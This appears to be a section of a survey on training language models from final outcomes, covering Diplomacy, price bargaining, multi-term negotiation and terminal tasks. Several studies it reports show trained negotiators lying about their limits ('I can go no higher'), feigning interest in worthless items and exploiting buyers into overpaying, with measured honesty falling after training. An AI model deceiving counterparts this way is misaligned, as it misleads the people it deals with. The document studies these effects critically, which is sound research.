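A language model can approach the same decision one unit at a time. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, have their model choose an order for the first unit, then one for the second that takes the first into account, and so on:

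π(a₁, …, a_D | s) = π(a₁ | s) · π(a₂ | s, a₁) · … · π(a_D | s, a₁, …, a_(D−1))

Ten units with 26 possible orders each have about 10^14 combinations of orders. A model that chooses one unit's order at a time picks from only about 26 options at each step. This makes the choices easier to express, but it doesn't reduce the number of combinations, and the model still has to learn which early choices lead to good ones. For example, a support order for the third unit may be useless unless the seventh makes the right move.

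Xu and colleagues used search to provide that information. They had DipNet play games, then used Jacob and colleagues' search to estimate the value of complete sets of orders. From these estimates they derived a value for each unit's order, which reflects how good the remaining possible combinations are. They trained the model to imitate the recorded orders, giving more weight to those with higher values. They proved that the ideal unit-by-unit policy gives every combination the same probability as the search's policy would.

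The researchers tested the two parts of the method separately, with the model playing alone against six DipNets.

| Orders chosen | Trained on Diplomacy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | No | 0.2% |
| All at once | Yes | 0.8% |
| Unit by unit | No | 9.9% |
| Unit by unit | Yes | 29.4% |

Splitting the decision helped even without training, so the language model already contained some useful information that it couldn't use when it had to write all the orders together. Training added little until the researchers split the decision.

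In games among several programs, none of which searched during play, DipLLM scored 23.0%. Cicero, a 2022 program that Meta built for the full game with negotiation, scored 20.8%. Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of Cicero's training data, but they estimated Cicero's data from the number of processors it used. The comparison also leaves out the human games used to train DipNet and the language model's pretraining text. They acknowledge that DipLLM depends on data from other programs' searches. The result is therefore evidence that a language model can learn from the results of a search with little additional data, but not that it could have discovered those strategies from final scores.

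General-purpose models can play Diplomacy without any training on it, though those from 2025 often struggled with the orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) listed every legal move in the prompt, but the game still rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders. Changing the prompt removed part of the difficulty. Prompts that encouraged attacks cut the share of hold orders from one small model, Mistral-Small, from 58.9% to 24.1%, and raised another small model's wins from three games out of ten to nine.

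In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 8 billion parameters on Diplomacy and five other games. A second agent divides past games into reusable skills, such as scouting a border or defending a province, and the model looks these up as it plays. The trained model was competitive with much larger ones in the multiplayer games. The model also received rewards during play and for following its chosen skill, so the result doesn't show how much it could have learned from the final score alone.

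## Language models that bargain over a price

A program that learns to bargain has to complete whole negotiations and learn from their outcomes because, unlike a Diplomacy program, it can't calculate what its offers will lead to.

The buyer has a *budget* B, the most it may pay, and the seller has a *cost* C, the least it may accept. The *surplus* is B − C. If the two sides agree on a price P, the buyer gains B − P and the seller gains P − C. Each side has access only to its own limit, but the training system has access to both, so it can easily check the result.

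Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used the buyer's share of the surplus as its reward:

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

The buyer gets a reward of 0 if the negotiation ends without a deal and −1 if it offers more than its budget. One test item was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24, which leaves a surplus of $32.76. A buyer that pays $30 keeps $26 of this surplus and gets a reward of 26/32.76, or about 0.79. The reward would be 1 at a price of $23.24 and 0 at $56, the same as for no deal.

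When the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost, the buyer should walk away. Liu and colleagues describe the penalty for making a deal in this case as graded between −1 and 0, but their formula always makes it −1. For example, with a budget of $20 and a cost of $25, the lowest price the seller can accept is $25, which gives −5/5 = −1. Higher prices give values below −1, which the system raises to −1.

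### How the buyer's strategy changed

The buyer was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. It trained on 802 products from a record of Amazon prices, and the researchers kept another 128 for testing. A fixed copy of the same model played the seller. The training system blocked any reply in which the seller went below its cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from such mistakes. In each of 60 rounds of training, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, for a total of about 31,000 negotiations. GRPO compared the eight results for each product.

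Even before training, the buyer reached a deal in 73% of test negotiations, so it didn't have to wait for a first success. When all eight negotiations over a product ended in a deal, the graded reward still ranked them by price.

Before training, the buyer opened with offers close to its full budget. In the first 12 rounds it learned to open much lower, and its reward rose. Between rounds 12 and 20 it opened so low that the seller often refused to deal, and the reward stalled. A buyer that captures 90% of the surplus in each deal but closes only half its negotiations averages 45% of the surplus, while one that captures 60% and closes 90% averages 54%. Over the next ten rounds, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals. From round 30 to round 60 it lowered them again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

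Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion, reporting that negotiations grew longer as the buyer talked the seller down. However, they report in their appendix that negotiations where a deal was possible were longest around round 20 and later became shorter. They also didn't test the same offers with different wording, so the buyer may mainly have learned which sequences of numbers this seller accepts.

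The table compares the trained buyer with untrained ones, first against the seller used in its training and then against GPT-5.4, a stronger model that was not used in its training.

| Buyer | Reward, practice seller | Deals closed | Reward, GPT-5.4 as seller | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.18 | 91.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.34 | 91.2% | 0.11 | 90.6% |
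| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73.4% | −0.27 | 60.5% |

The first comparison favours the trained buyer, since only that buyer had practised against the seller. Against GPT-5.4, it still earned more than twice as much as the best rival, although it closed fewer deals. The paper reports 0.408 as both the buyer's average reward and its share of the surplus on closed deals. These can't both be right, because a quarter of the negotiations failed and earned 0. Dividing the reward by the deal rate suggests a share of about 54%, compared with 84% against the practice seller.

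### When a bad deal costs nothing

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters as both buyers and sellers, using a reward that didn't penalise deals at a loss. The outcome part of the reward was the model's share of the surplus if it made a profitable deal, and 0 if it made no deal or a deal at a loss. In about 35% of the scenarios, the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's limit, so the right result was no deal.

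Suppose a seller with a cost of $100 faces a buyer who can pay at most $90. The seller gets a reward of 0 if it refuses to deal, but also if it sells for $85 and loses $15, so training does not favor refusing. In scenarios where a profitable deal is possible, accepting gets a higher reward than refusing. Training can therefore strengthen a general tendency to accept without ever correcting it.

Training had two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, then went through reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 on the other side. These are some of the results against GPT-4.1:

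| Result | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer: share of surplus on closed deals | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller: possible deals closed | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller: deals made when none made sense | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

After imitation training, the models held out for better prices, and the larger seller walked away from half of the deals it could have made. Reinforcement learning reversed both effects. Against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training, the 8B seller's rate of senseless deals was 4.0% before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

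Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which favours closing a deal and scores a sensible refusal like a bad acceptance. This fits the 14B seller, which closed more deals at worse prices after reinforcement learning. Its average share of the available surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero, rose from at most about a third after imitation to about 40% after reinforcement learning.

A preference for closing deals doesn't explain the 8B buyer's results as well. After imitation, this buyer closed 69.8% of possible deals and kept 40.8% of the surplus on each, for an average of about 28% across all possible deals. After reinforcement learning, it kept 20.4% on each, so its average would have fallen even if it had closed every deal. The preference can't explain why training lowered the average it was supposed to raise. One possible reason is that the full reward also included up to 1.5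 points for valid commands and consistent offers, compared with 1 point for the surplus.

Bergemann and colleagues suggest explicitly penalizing deals made at a loss. Liu and colleagues' results support this, since their buyer went over budget in 10.4% of test negotiations before training and 0.1% afterwards. But the two studies differ in other ways too, and the lack of a penalty didn't harm every model. The 14B seller made senseless deals at most 0.25% of the time at every stage.

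### Why the deal rate is a weak measure

A deal rate counts a poor deal as much as a good one. It also counts mistakes as successes unless the cases where no deal makes sense are separated out. In a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran between untrained models, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of such cases when OpenAI's o3 was the buyer.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that scores cases where a deal is possible separately from cases where none is. Each model tested bargains with a program whose hidden limit and rules the evaluators know. The program decides what to offer and when to accept, and a second language model only puts those decisions into words. Where a deal is possible, the average share of the surplus that a model gets is its deal rate multiplied by its average share on the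 deals it closes.

| Bargainer | Possible deals closed | Average share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 38.7% |

The fixed rule gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. It closed as many deals as the best language models but captured little more than half as much surplus as Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 closed fewer deals than Doubao but earned far more. Among the language models that closed at least 97% of possible deals, the average share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%.

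### Choosing whom to bargain with

In July 2026, three months after the buyer study, mostly the same team published a harder version of the task. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the learner is a seller with three possible buyers, each in a separate conversation. It can send each buyer up to three messages but only seven in total, so it has to decide how to divide them among the buyers.

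One buyer can pay 40% to 55% of the list price, another 65% to 80%, and the third 100% to 115%. The seller doesn't know which is which, and all three open with offers between 25% and 30% of the list price. The trained buyer from the earlier study plays all three. The seller's reward for a deal is

R = (P − C) / (L − C)

where L is the list price, with a maximum of 1. No deal earns 0, and offering to sell below cost earns −1.

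For example, a baby product had a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. The untrained seller talked to only one buyer and sold for $19.00, for a reward of 0.25/16.24, or about 0.015. The trained seller asked each of the three buyers for the full list price. One buyer raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted for a reward of 0.85.

The seller learned these skills in stages. In the first 12 of 72 training steps, it almost entirely stopped selling below cost. It then closed more deals, but at low prices and with whichever buyer was ready to agree. It began to find the buyer with the largest budget only after about step 30, when its prices also rose.

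The trained seller's average reward on new products was 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1, the best untrained seller. The trained seller sold to the buyer with the largest budget in 99.5% of its deals. GPT-5.1 did so in only 38.2%, even though it contacted more buyers on average, so the trained seller's advantage came from how it used the buyers' replies.

Part of that advantage may be specific to the training setup, in which exactly one buyer could always pay the list price. Asking everyone for the list price and waiting to see who moves toward it is a very good way to find that buyer. The researchers then used five buyers, drew every budget at random between 40% and 115% of the list price, and let buyers choose their own opening offers. Under these conditions, the trained seller's reward was 0.54, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.1.

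The trained seller closed 70.7% of its deals in this test, while GPT-5.1 closed 95.1%. With five random budgets, the chance that at least one buyer can pay the full list price is about 67%. The trained seller's deal rate therefore fits a strategy of holding out for close to the list price, though the study doesn't test this. The trained seller found the buyer with the largest budget in 70.7% of its deals, only slightly better than the 63.7% it would have achieved by choosing the highest opening offer.

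### Learning the habits of one counterpart

A learner that practises against one model may learn how to bargain or only that model's habits. The trained buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41 against GPT-5.4, but every other buyer in the table also did worse against GPT-5.4, so the fall isn't enough to determine which the trained buyer learned.

A better comparison is how much training improved the buyer against each seller. Its reward rose by 0.75 against the practice seller and by 0.68 against GPT-5.4. These similar gains overstate how much bargaining skill carried over, because the untrained buyer went over budget in 32.4% of its negotiations with GPT-5.4, losing 1 point each time. Ending those violations accounted for about 0.32 of the gain against GPT-5.4, but only 0.10 of the gain against the practice seller. The rest, from better prices and more deals, was about 0.65 against the practice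 seller and 0.36 against GPT-5.4, so slightly more than half of the bargaining skill carried over.

Liu and colleagues also told the practice seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost everything. The trained buyer earned rewards of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.12 respectively, and beat every untrained model each time. The size of its lead is less certain, because the main text gives GPT-5.4 a reward of 0.13 against the insulting seller and the appendix gives 0.23. These tests also changed only the seller's instructions, so the buyer still faced the model it had trained against. The multi-buyer study has a similar limitation, because its "diverse" buyers were three versions saved at different points in one training run.

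Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) found clearer evidence of overfitting in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*. They trained sellers to negotiate contracts with several terms against two GPT models, then tested them against two new buyers: GPT-5.6-Terra, from the same family, and Claude Sonnet 5, from another company. One small seller, trained with an unusually high learning rate, improved by an average of 0.050 points across the two buyers. It scored 0.175 points higher against the GPT buyer than against Claude, compared with a difference of 0.032 to 0.079 for other versions of the same seller. These figures imply that it gained 0.10 to 0.12 points against the GPT buyer and roughly none against Claude.

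An average over both buyers would have hidden this. Tabacof and Joglekar tested only one buyer from each family, so they can't say whether the family or the particular model made the difference. Their sellers trained at lower learning rates didn't show the same concentration, so training against a narrow set of opponents doesn't always produce it.

### False statements that the reward pays for

The two cologne negotiations also differ in how truthful the buyers were. The untrained buyer offered $56 and called it "my max budget", which was true. The seller accepted, and the buyer earned nothing. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25, and then wrote: "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer." That was false, because it could have gone $26 higher. The seller accepted, and the buyer earned 0.79.

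The reward depends only on the price, so when a negotiation containing the false sentence ends at a good price, GRPO makes that sentence more likely along with the offers around it. This would happen even if the seller had ignored the sentence and responded only to the number. The trained seller in the multi-buyer study behaved similarly. It told a buyer that it could not go below $34.99, although its cost was $18.75, and later sold for $32.50.

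Such transcripts don't prove that training made the models less truthful, because the untrained seller of the cologne also claimed that it couldn't go below $30, although its cost was $23.24. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured the effect of training on honesty directly. They trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to buy or sell everyday goods such as rice and soap, with its share of the surplus as the reward. GPT-5.2, given both sides' true limits, then rated honesty in the negotiations from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness, even against one's own interest).

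Training a buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus, and training a seller raised it by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. Honesty ratings fell by 0.35 points for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller, although the reward had no term for deception. The evidence comes from one small model trained without written reasoning, and another model rated its honesty, but the ratings fell with both training methods and in both roles.

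One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. If the seller's limit is $1 and the buyer's is $2, a sale at $2.20 gives the seller 120% of the $1 surplus and costs the buyer $0.20. The seller's reward was not capped at the buyer's limit, and the untrained buyer sometimes agreed to overpay. A seller trained this way can learn to look for buyers who make mistakes. Liu and colleagues' systems prevent this by blocking any move in which the learner's counterpart breaks its own limit.

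The results don't show that the false statements caused the higher profits. In the same study, untrained models that knew both limits often misled a counterpart that knew only its own limit, yet usually got less than half of the surplus. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to negotiate against itself, its messages stayed bland while its offers became more extreme. More negotiations then failed, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available surplus.

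The training system knows the buyer's true budget, so it could penalise false statements such as "I can go no higher". Vaguer claims, such as being "really tight on budget", are harder to check. Miceli-Barone and colleagues recommend changing the reward, adding outside honesty constraints or training explicitly against deception before anyone deploys such negotiators.

### Many possible messages, one number to agree on

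In Liu and colleagues' training runs, the buyer could write up to six messages of 300 tokens each. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that allows about 10^9000 different sequences of messages. But the contract is a single price, so a buyer with a budget of $56 has only 5,600 possible contracts in whole cents, or 56 in whole dollars.

Unlike the codes of the silent combination lock, these prices also have a natural order. A seller that would refuse $25 would also refuse $24, so one honest answer can rule out many prices at once. If a seller truthfully answered whether it would accept each price it was asked about, 13 questions would be enough to find its lowest acceptable price to the cent, and six to find it to the dollar.

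Bargaining is still difficult because real sellers don't answer truthfully. The cologne seller turned down $25 even though that was above its cost. The learner has to judge when a refusal is final and how far it can push before the other side leaves. The price-bargaining studies test this ability, but not whether a learner can find a good contract among millions.

Liu and colleagues' two studies also leave open how much the wording matters, because neither compares the trained model with a simple script that makes similar offers in fixed sentences. TERMS-Bench offers some evidence that words influence untrained models, though not helpfully. All 13 models captured less surplus, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, when the other side's messages contained real clues about its attitude.

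In these tasks, every price between the buyer's and seller's limits produces the same total surplus. No other contract would be better for both of them, so even a perfect bargainer could only divide that surplus.

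## Deals with many terms

When a contract has several terms, the parties can do more than divide a fixed surplus, because some combinations of terms are better than others for both of them. Each added term also multiplies the number of possible contracts. Ten terms with five options each allow about 9.8 million contracts, and twenty such terms allow about 95 trillion.

How hard it is to find a good deal among these depends on how the parties value them. In the simplest case, a party's value for a deal x is a weighted sum over its terms:

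U(x) = w₁·e₁(x₁) + w₂·e₂(x₂) + … + wₙ·eₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the option chosen for term i, eᵢ rates that option from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the term's weight. With ten terms of five options each, the value of all 9.8 million deals can be calculated from 50 numbers, one for each option. A party can find its favourite deal by picking its best option for each term, without comparing whole deals.

Terms can also interact. Early delivery of a machine may be worth nothing to a buyer unless the seller also installs it. For deals with ten terms and five options per term, if any two terms can interact, describing the value of every deal takes up to 1,125 numbers, 25 for each of the 45 pairs. If every combination can matter, the description may need a separate number for each of the 9.8 million deals. The value of one deal then gives no information about the value of similar ones.

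### Trades that help both sides

A deal is *Pareto-efficient* if no other possible deal is better for one party without being worse for the other. Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating the price and delivery date of a machine. The buyer gets 3 points for a low price and 7 for fast delivery, while the seller gets 7 points for a high price and 3 for slow delivery.

| Deal | Buyer's points | Seller's points |
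|---|---|---|
| Low price, slow delivery | 3 | 3 |
| High price, fast delivery | 7 | 7 |
| Low price, fast delivery | 10 | 0 |
| High price, slow delivery | 0 | 10 |

If the buyer and seller are about to settle on a low price and slow delivery, the buyer can offer to pay more for faster delivery, and both gain 4 points. The other three deals are efficient, including the two lopsided ones, so an efficient deal need not be fair.

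If each party's value for a deal is the sum of its values for the individual terms, someone who knew both parties' values could easily find an efficient deal by picking the option with the highest combined value for each term. In practice, neither side knows the other's values, and each may have a reason to misstate its own.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained a neural network to negotiate in English over five to seven books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, and the whole set was worth 10 points to each side. Both sides scored 0 if they failed to agree. There were at most 36 ways to divide the items, so the program could check them all, and the hard part was the conversation.

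The network first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It then practised in 4,086 simulated conversations with a copy of this imitation model, using a policy gradient with its own final score as the reward. The researchers never updated the copy, because when both sides learned, their messages drifted away from human language. To keep the network's language human-like, they also followed every four reinforcement learning updates with one update on the human conversations. The trained network still predicted human messages slightly less well than the imitation model did, though this may partly reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

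Some versions also searched during the conversation. They drafted ten messages, simulated five continuations of each and sent the message with the highest average score. In the scores below, a failed negotiation counts as 0.

| Agent | Score against imitation model | Deals closed | Score against people | Deals closed | Efficient deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
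| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Search | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that training on outcomes beat imitation in negotiations with people holds only for the deals that closed. When failed negotiations are counted, reinforcement learning lowered the average score. The trained agents often repeated the same demand in different words, which worked on the partner they trained with, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

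The agents also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them. In one conversation, an agent that valued only the hats asked for everything except the ball. It then conceded the books and got the full 10 points.

### Choosing a target value, then a deal

Much of the later research uses programs that exchange formal offers instead of sentences. Many of these programs have competed in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which began in 2010.

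A policy that chooses directly among thousands of deals may need a separate output for each one. In *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues*, Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2020) avoid this by having a neural network choose only how much value to demand. Their program, ANESIA, neither makes nor accepts an offer below that target. To find a suitable offer, it estimates the opponent's preferences from the options the opponent asks for most often, then runs an evolutionary search for deals that are close to efficient.

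The network's action is a single number, however many deals are possible. But the program still has to search for a deal that meets the target, and that search gets harder as the number of possible deals grows.

ANESIA also uses *strategy templates*, which divide a negotiation into phases and offer several tactics for each. One learned strategy conceded little for the first 40% of the negotiation and then proposed near-efficient deals. In the last 10%, it made small changes to the opponent's latest offer. An evolutionary search chose these tactics, while reinforcement learning set the target value.

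ANESIA negotiated against programs from the 2017, 2018 and 2019 competitions in eight scenarios with 48 to 15,625 possible deals. It averaged 0.95 out of 1 on the deals it closed, more than any opponent, but it reached a deal in only 51% of its negotiations. Over all negotiations it averaged 0.66, compared with 0.76 for the best competition program. That program was given its user's exact preferences, while ANESIA had to estimate them from a partial ranking. But another program that also had to estimate them averaged 0.74.

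Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2022), in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation*, used reinforcement learning to choose the tactics too, so that the tactics could change from one scenario to the next. Against the 2018 programs in the same eight scenarios, the new version reached a deal in 91% of its negotiations and averaged 0.86 overall, compared with 78% and 0.74 for ANESIA. Both versions began by imitating existing programs and earned rewards for good offers they received during negotiations, so neither learned from outcomes alone.

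### One output for each term

In 2023, Higa, Fujita and colleagues, in *Reward-Based Negotiating Agent Strategies*, gave the policy a separate set of outputs for each term:

π(offer | s) = π₁(x₁ | s) · π₂(x₂ | s) · … · πₙ(xₙ | s)

Here, s is the state of the negotiation, including the latest offers and the time left. Another output decides whether to accept the opponent's offer. Ten terms with five options each then need 50 outputs for making offers, instead of one for each of the 9.8 million possible offers. The only reward came at the end of the negotiation and was the value of the deal, or −1 if there was none.

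The researchers compared this with a policy that used the same learning algorithm but had one output per deal. The table also shows how well the opponents, hand-written programs that included past competition winners, did against one another.

| Scenario | Approximate number of deals | Hand-written programs | One output per deal | One output set per term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 10 | 0.842 | 0.845 | 0.848 |
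| Thompson | 1,000 | 0.537 | 0.622 | 0.746 |
| Car | 10,000 | 0.741 | 0.894 | 0.944 |
| Energy | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.738 |

Separate outputs made almost no difference with ten deals but made a large difference in some bigger scenarios. An older learner, which had one output per deal and used a different algorithm, often failed to reach agreement in large scenarios and averaged only 0.359 in the energy scenario.

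The comparison with hand-written programs is less fair, because only the learned policies were prepared for the specific test. Higa and colleagues trained a new policy for each combination of scenario and opponent, kept the best of ten training runs, and tested it on the same combination.

Choosing each term independently can also produce packages whose terms don't fit together. Suppose two packages are equally good: a high price with full service and a low price with no service. A policy that gives each option a 50% chance and draws the terms independently will offer a mismatched package half the time. The Diplomacy model DipLLM avoids this problem by choosing each unit's order based on the earlier ones.

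*Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025), a Leiden University dissertation, describes a network that can handle negotiations with different numbers of terms and options. It represents a negotiation as a graph, with one node for each option, one for each term and one for the whole negotiation. The network applies the same learned functions to every option, so adding terms or options adds no parameters.

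Renting trained this network on randomly generated scenarios with 200 to 1,000 possible deals. It did well against four simple programs in scenarios not used in training. When Renting added programs from the 2022 competition to the network's opponents, its results fell sharply, even against the simple programs. One likely reason is that the network receives only the latest offers and how often each option has come up, so it has little information for adapting to an opponent. Many competition programs also refuse offers until the deadline, so a learner has to make many unsuccessful offers before it can earn a reward.

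Renting also warns that a program's average score depends on which other programs take part. A program that beats a group of past winners may therefore have adapted to that group without being better in general.

### Language models with up to ten terms

A language model can read the terms of an unfamiliar contract and may already know that people trade one term for another. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models, without further training, make such trades in a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. If we count in whole days, percentage points and thousands of dollars, about 39 million contracts fall within both sides' ranges.

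Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They identified these priorities correctly in their written reasoning but made poor use of them. When only the seller had the list, the seller's average value fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost no increase in price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

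Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% among agents that knew each other's priorities.

Tabacof and Joglekar trained models to act as sellers negotiating contracts of this kind, with seven to ten terms. The reward was the final deal's value to the seller, from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there was no deal, minus small penalties for invalid messages and long negotiations. With the better of two learning rates, the average score rose from 0.525 to 0.601 for a seller with 12 billion parameters and from 0.542 to 0.623 for one with 31 billion.

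Each of these sellers trained on about 7,200 negotiations, a tiny fraction of the number of possible contracts. But even before training, the sellers closed at least 84% of their test negotiations, so they didn't need long to get a first success. The prompt also stated their preferences, so they only had to learn how to get more from the buyer.

For these two sellers, 75% to 81% of the gain came from terms on which the buyer's and seller's interests directly conflict. At the lower learning rate, buyers lost about nine-tenths of what the sellers gained, so the combined value of the deals hardly changed. At the higher rate, buyers lost about half as much as the sellers gained, and combined value rose by about 0.04. The reward doesn't include the buyer's value, so training favours trades that help both sides only to the extent that they help the seller.

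Training also changed how these sellers opened. At the higher rate, the 12-billion-parameter seller named specific terms in its first message in 77% of negotiations, up from 2%, and the larger one did so almost every time. Opening high may be much of what they learned, since final prices tend to follow first offers. However, the 4.5-billion-parameter seller gained even more, 0.089 points, and opened this way only 21% of the time. Tabacof and Joglekar did not test a script that makes a fixed opening offer, so it is unclear how much of the gain it could match.

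### Building walking away into the reward

*The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous submission to the EMNLP conference on language processing, tests a stricter reward for tasks with several items or terms. This reward is meant to prevent the bias towards closing deals that Bergemann and colleagues found in price bargaining. The agent's reward is its share of the most it could get, provided that share is at least 40%. A worse deal earns −0.5, and no deal earns 0.

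The researchers trained two copies of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, one with this reward and one with the plain share. They used price bargaining, the book, hat and ball task, and a camping task with 64 ways to divide supplies. They also tested both copies on a job interview task with five terms, which neither had seen in training. This task allows 9,920 different contracts if hourly pay is in whole dollars. The averages in the last column count failed negotiations as 0.

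| Task | Reward | Deals closed | Share of maximum on closed deals | Average over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, hats and balls | Plain | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| | With threshold | 78% | 70% | 55% |
| Camping supplies | Plain | 78% | 58% | 45% |
| | With threshold | 76% | 58% | 44% |
| Job interview | Plain | 91% | 63% | 57% |
| | With threshold | 83% | 70% | 58% |

The threshold raised the quality of closed deals on two of the three tasks. On the task with books, hats and balls, it also raised the share of efficient deals from 29% to 50%. But when negotiations that end without a deal are included, the advantage is small on the other tasks. Each reward was also tested in only one training run.

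The threshold also differs from a real alternative, such as another job offer, which would justify turning down anything worse. An agent that walks away in these tasks gets nothing, so refusing a deal worth 30% of the maximum loses that 30%. Refusing helps only if the agent's firmness gets it better deals in other negotiations.

### How large a deal space researchers have tested

Higa and colleagues trained programs from final results alone on scenarios with about 10,000 possible deals, the most of any such study here where the number of deals is known. They trained the programs separately for each scenario and opponent. ANESIA handled slightly more deals, but it received rewards during each negotiation.

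Tabacof and Joglekar's contracts probably allow many more deals. If their ten-term car sale has ranges like those in Cosentino and colleagues' version, it allows tens of millions. However, Tabacof and Joglekar kept that sale out of training and tested each seller on it only 128 times. Only two of the eight gains they measured on it were clearly above zero.

In all of these studies, a deal's value to a party is the sum, or nearly the sum, of the values of its terms. So none of them tests outcome-only training on the hard case, where the value of one term depends on the others. Renting lists interacting terms among the cases that the dissertation's experiments don't cover, along with continuous terms, more than two parties, and human opponents.

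*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) comes closer to such interactions by simulating six countries that negotiate tariffs and shares of trade. Granting one supplier 30% of a market leaves 70% for the others, and an exporter that promises too much cannot deliver it all. A language model with ordinary prompting reached agreement 75% of the time but had an economic score of 57.1 out of 100. An agent that kept notes on how its earlier deals had turned out scored 68.8.

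Over 20 successive games, the note-taking agent's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. The agent learned from delayed results only by revising its notes, since the model's parameters never changed. No one has yet tested whether reinforcement learning on the final score could teach a model to make such deals without notes.

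## Long computer tasks: partial credit and which step earned it

A language model working at a computer may type hundreds of commands before the result is checked. It works in a *terminal*, a text window for controlling the machine, where it types a command, reads the output and types the next one. For example, it might have to find a faulty change among hundreds of versions of a program, fix it, rebuild the program and show that the fix works. A test program then checks the final state of the machine.

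Each command is free text, so the number of possible attempts grows with every token. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts of about 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 248,320, which allow about 10^54,000 different texts. Even if only 20 commands make sense at each step, there are 10^26 possible sequences of 20 commands and 10^65 of 50. As with the silent lock, longer tasks have a lower pass rate. An agent that picks a workable command 99% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes completes about 60% of 51-command tasks but only 5% of 300-command tasks.

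Suppose a failed attempt consists of 50 useful commands and one that deletes a file the final test needs. If four of the eight attempts in its GRPO group succeed, all 51 commands get an advantage of −1, so training makes the useful ones less likely along with the deletion. For the agent that is right 99% of the time, more than 97% of the commands penalised in failed attempts are workable.

Averaging over attempts can undo this. A useful command that appears in all eight attempts gets +1 four times and −1 four times, which cancels out, while the deletion appears only in failures and so gets only −1. But attempts soon diverge, each with its own files, error messages and plan. A useful 31st command may appear in only one attempt, and if that attempt fails, nothing in the group offsets the command's penalty.

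### Counting the checks that passed

Researchers at Tencent trained T1, a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters, on terminal tasks. The final test for such a task usually contains several checks. In one benchmark task, the agent must build version 2.2 of POV-Ray, an old graphics program. The three checks are that the source files belong to that version, that the finished program is in the right place, and that it draws a reference picture correctly. With a solved-or-not reward, an agent that passes two of the three gets 0, the same as if it had done nothing.

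Many of the 15,000 training tasks were too hard for the model to complete, so full successes were too rare to learn from. Yang and colleagues therefore used the reward

R = P / 20

where P is the number of checks passed. The median task has four checks and the largest about 35, so R can exceed 1. They preferred a count to a fraction because they had given harder tasks more checks. Passing 10 checks out of 20 earns 0.5 and passing 2 out of 4 earns 0.1, whereas a fraction would treat the two results as equal.

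The researchers call this a process reward, but the score comes only at the end of an attempt. To divide it among the steps, they trained a *critic*, a second network that predicts the final reward from the attempt so far. With their settings, the advantage of each token is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token.

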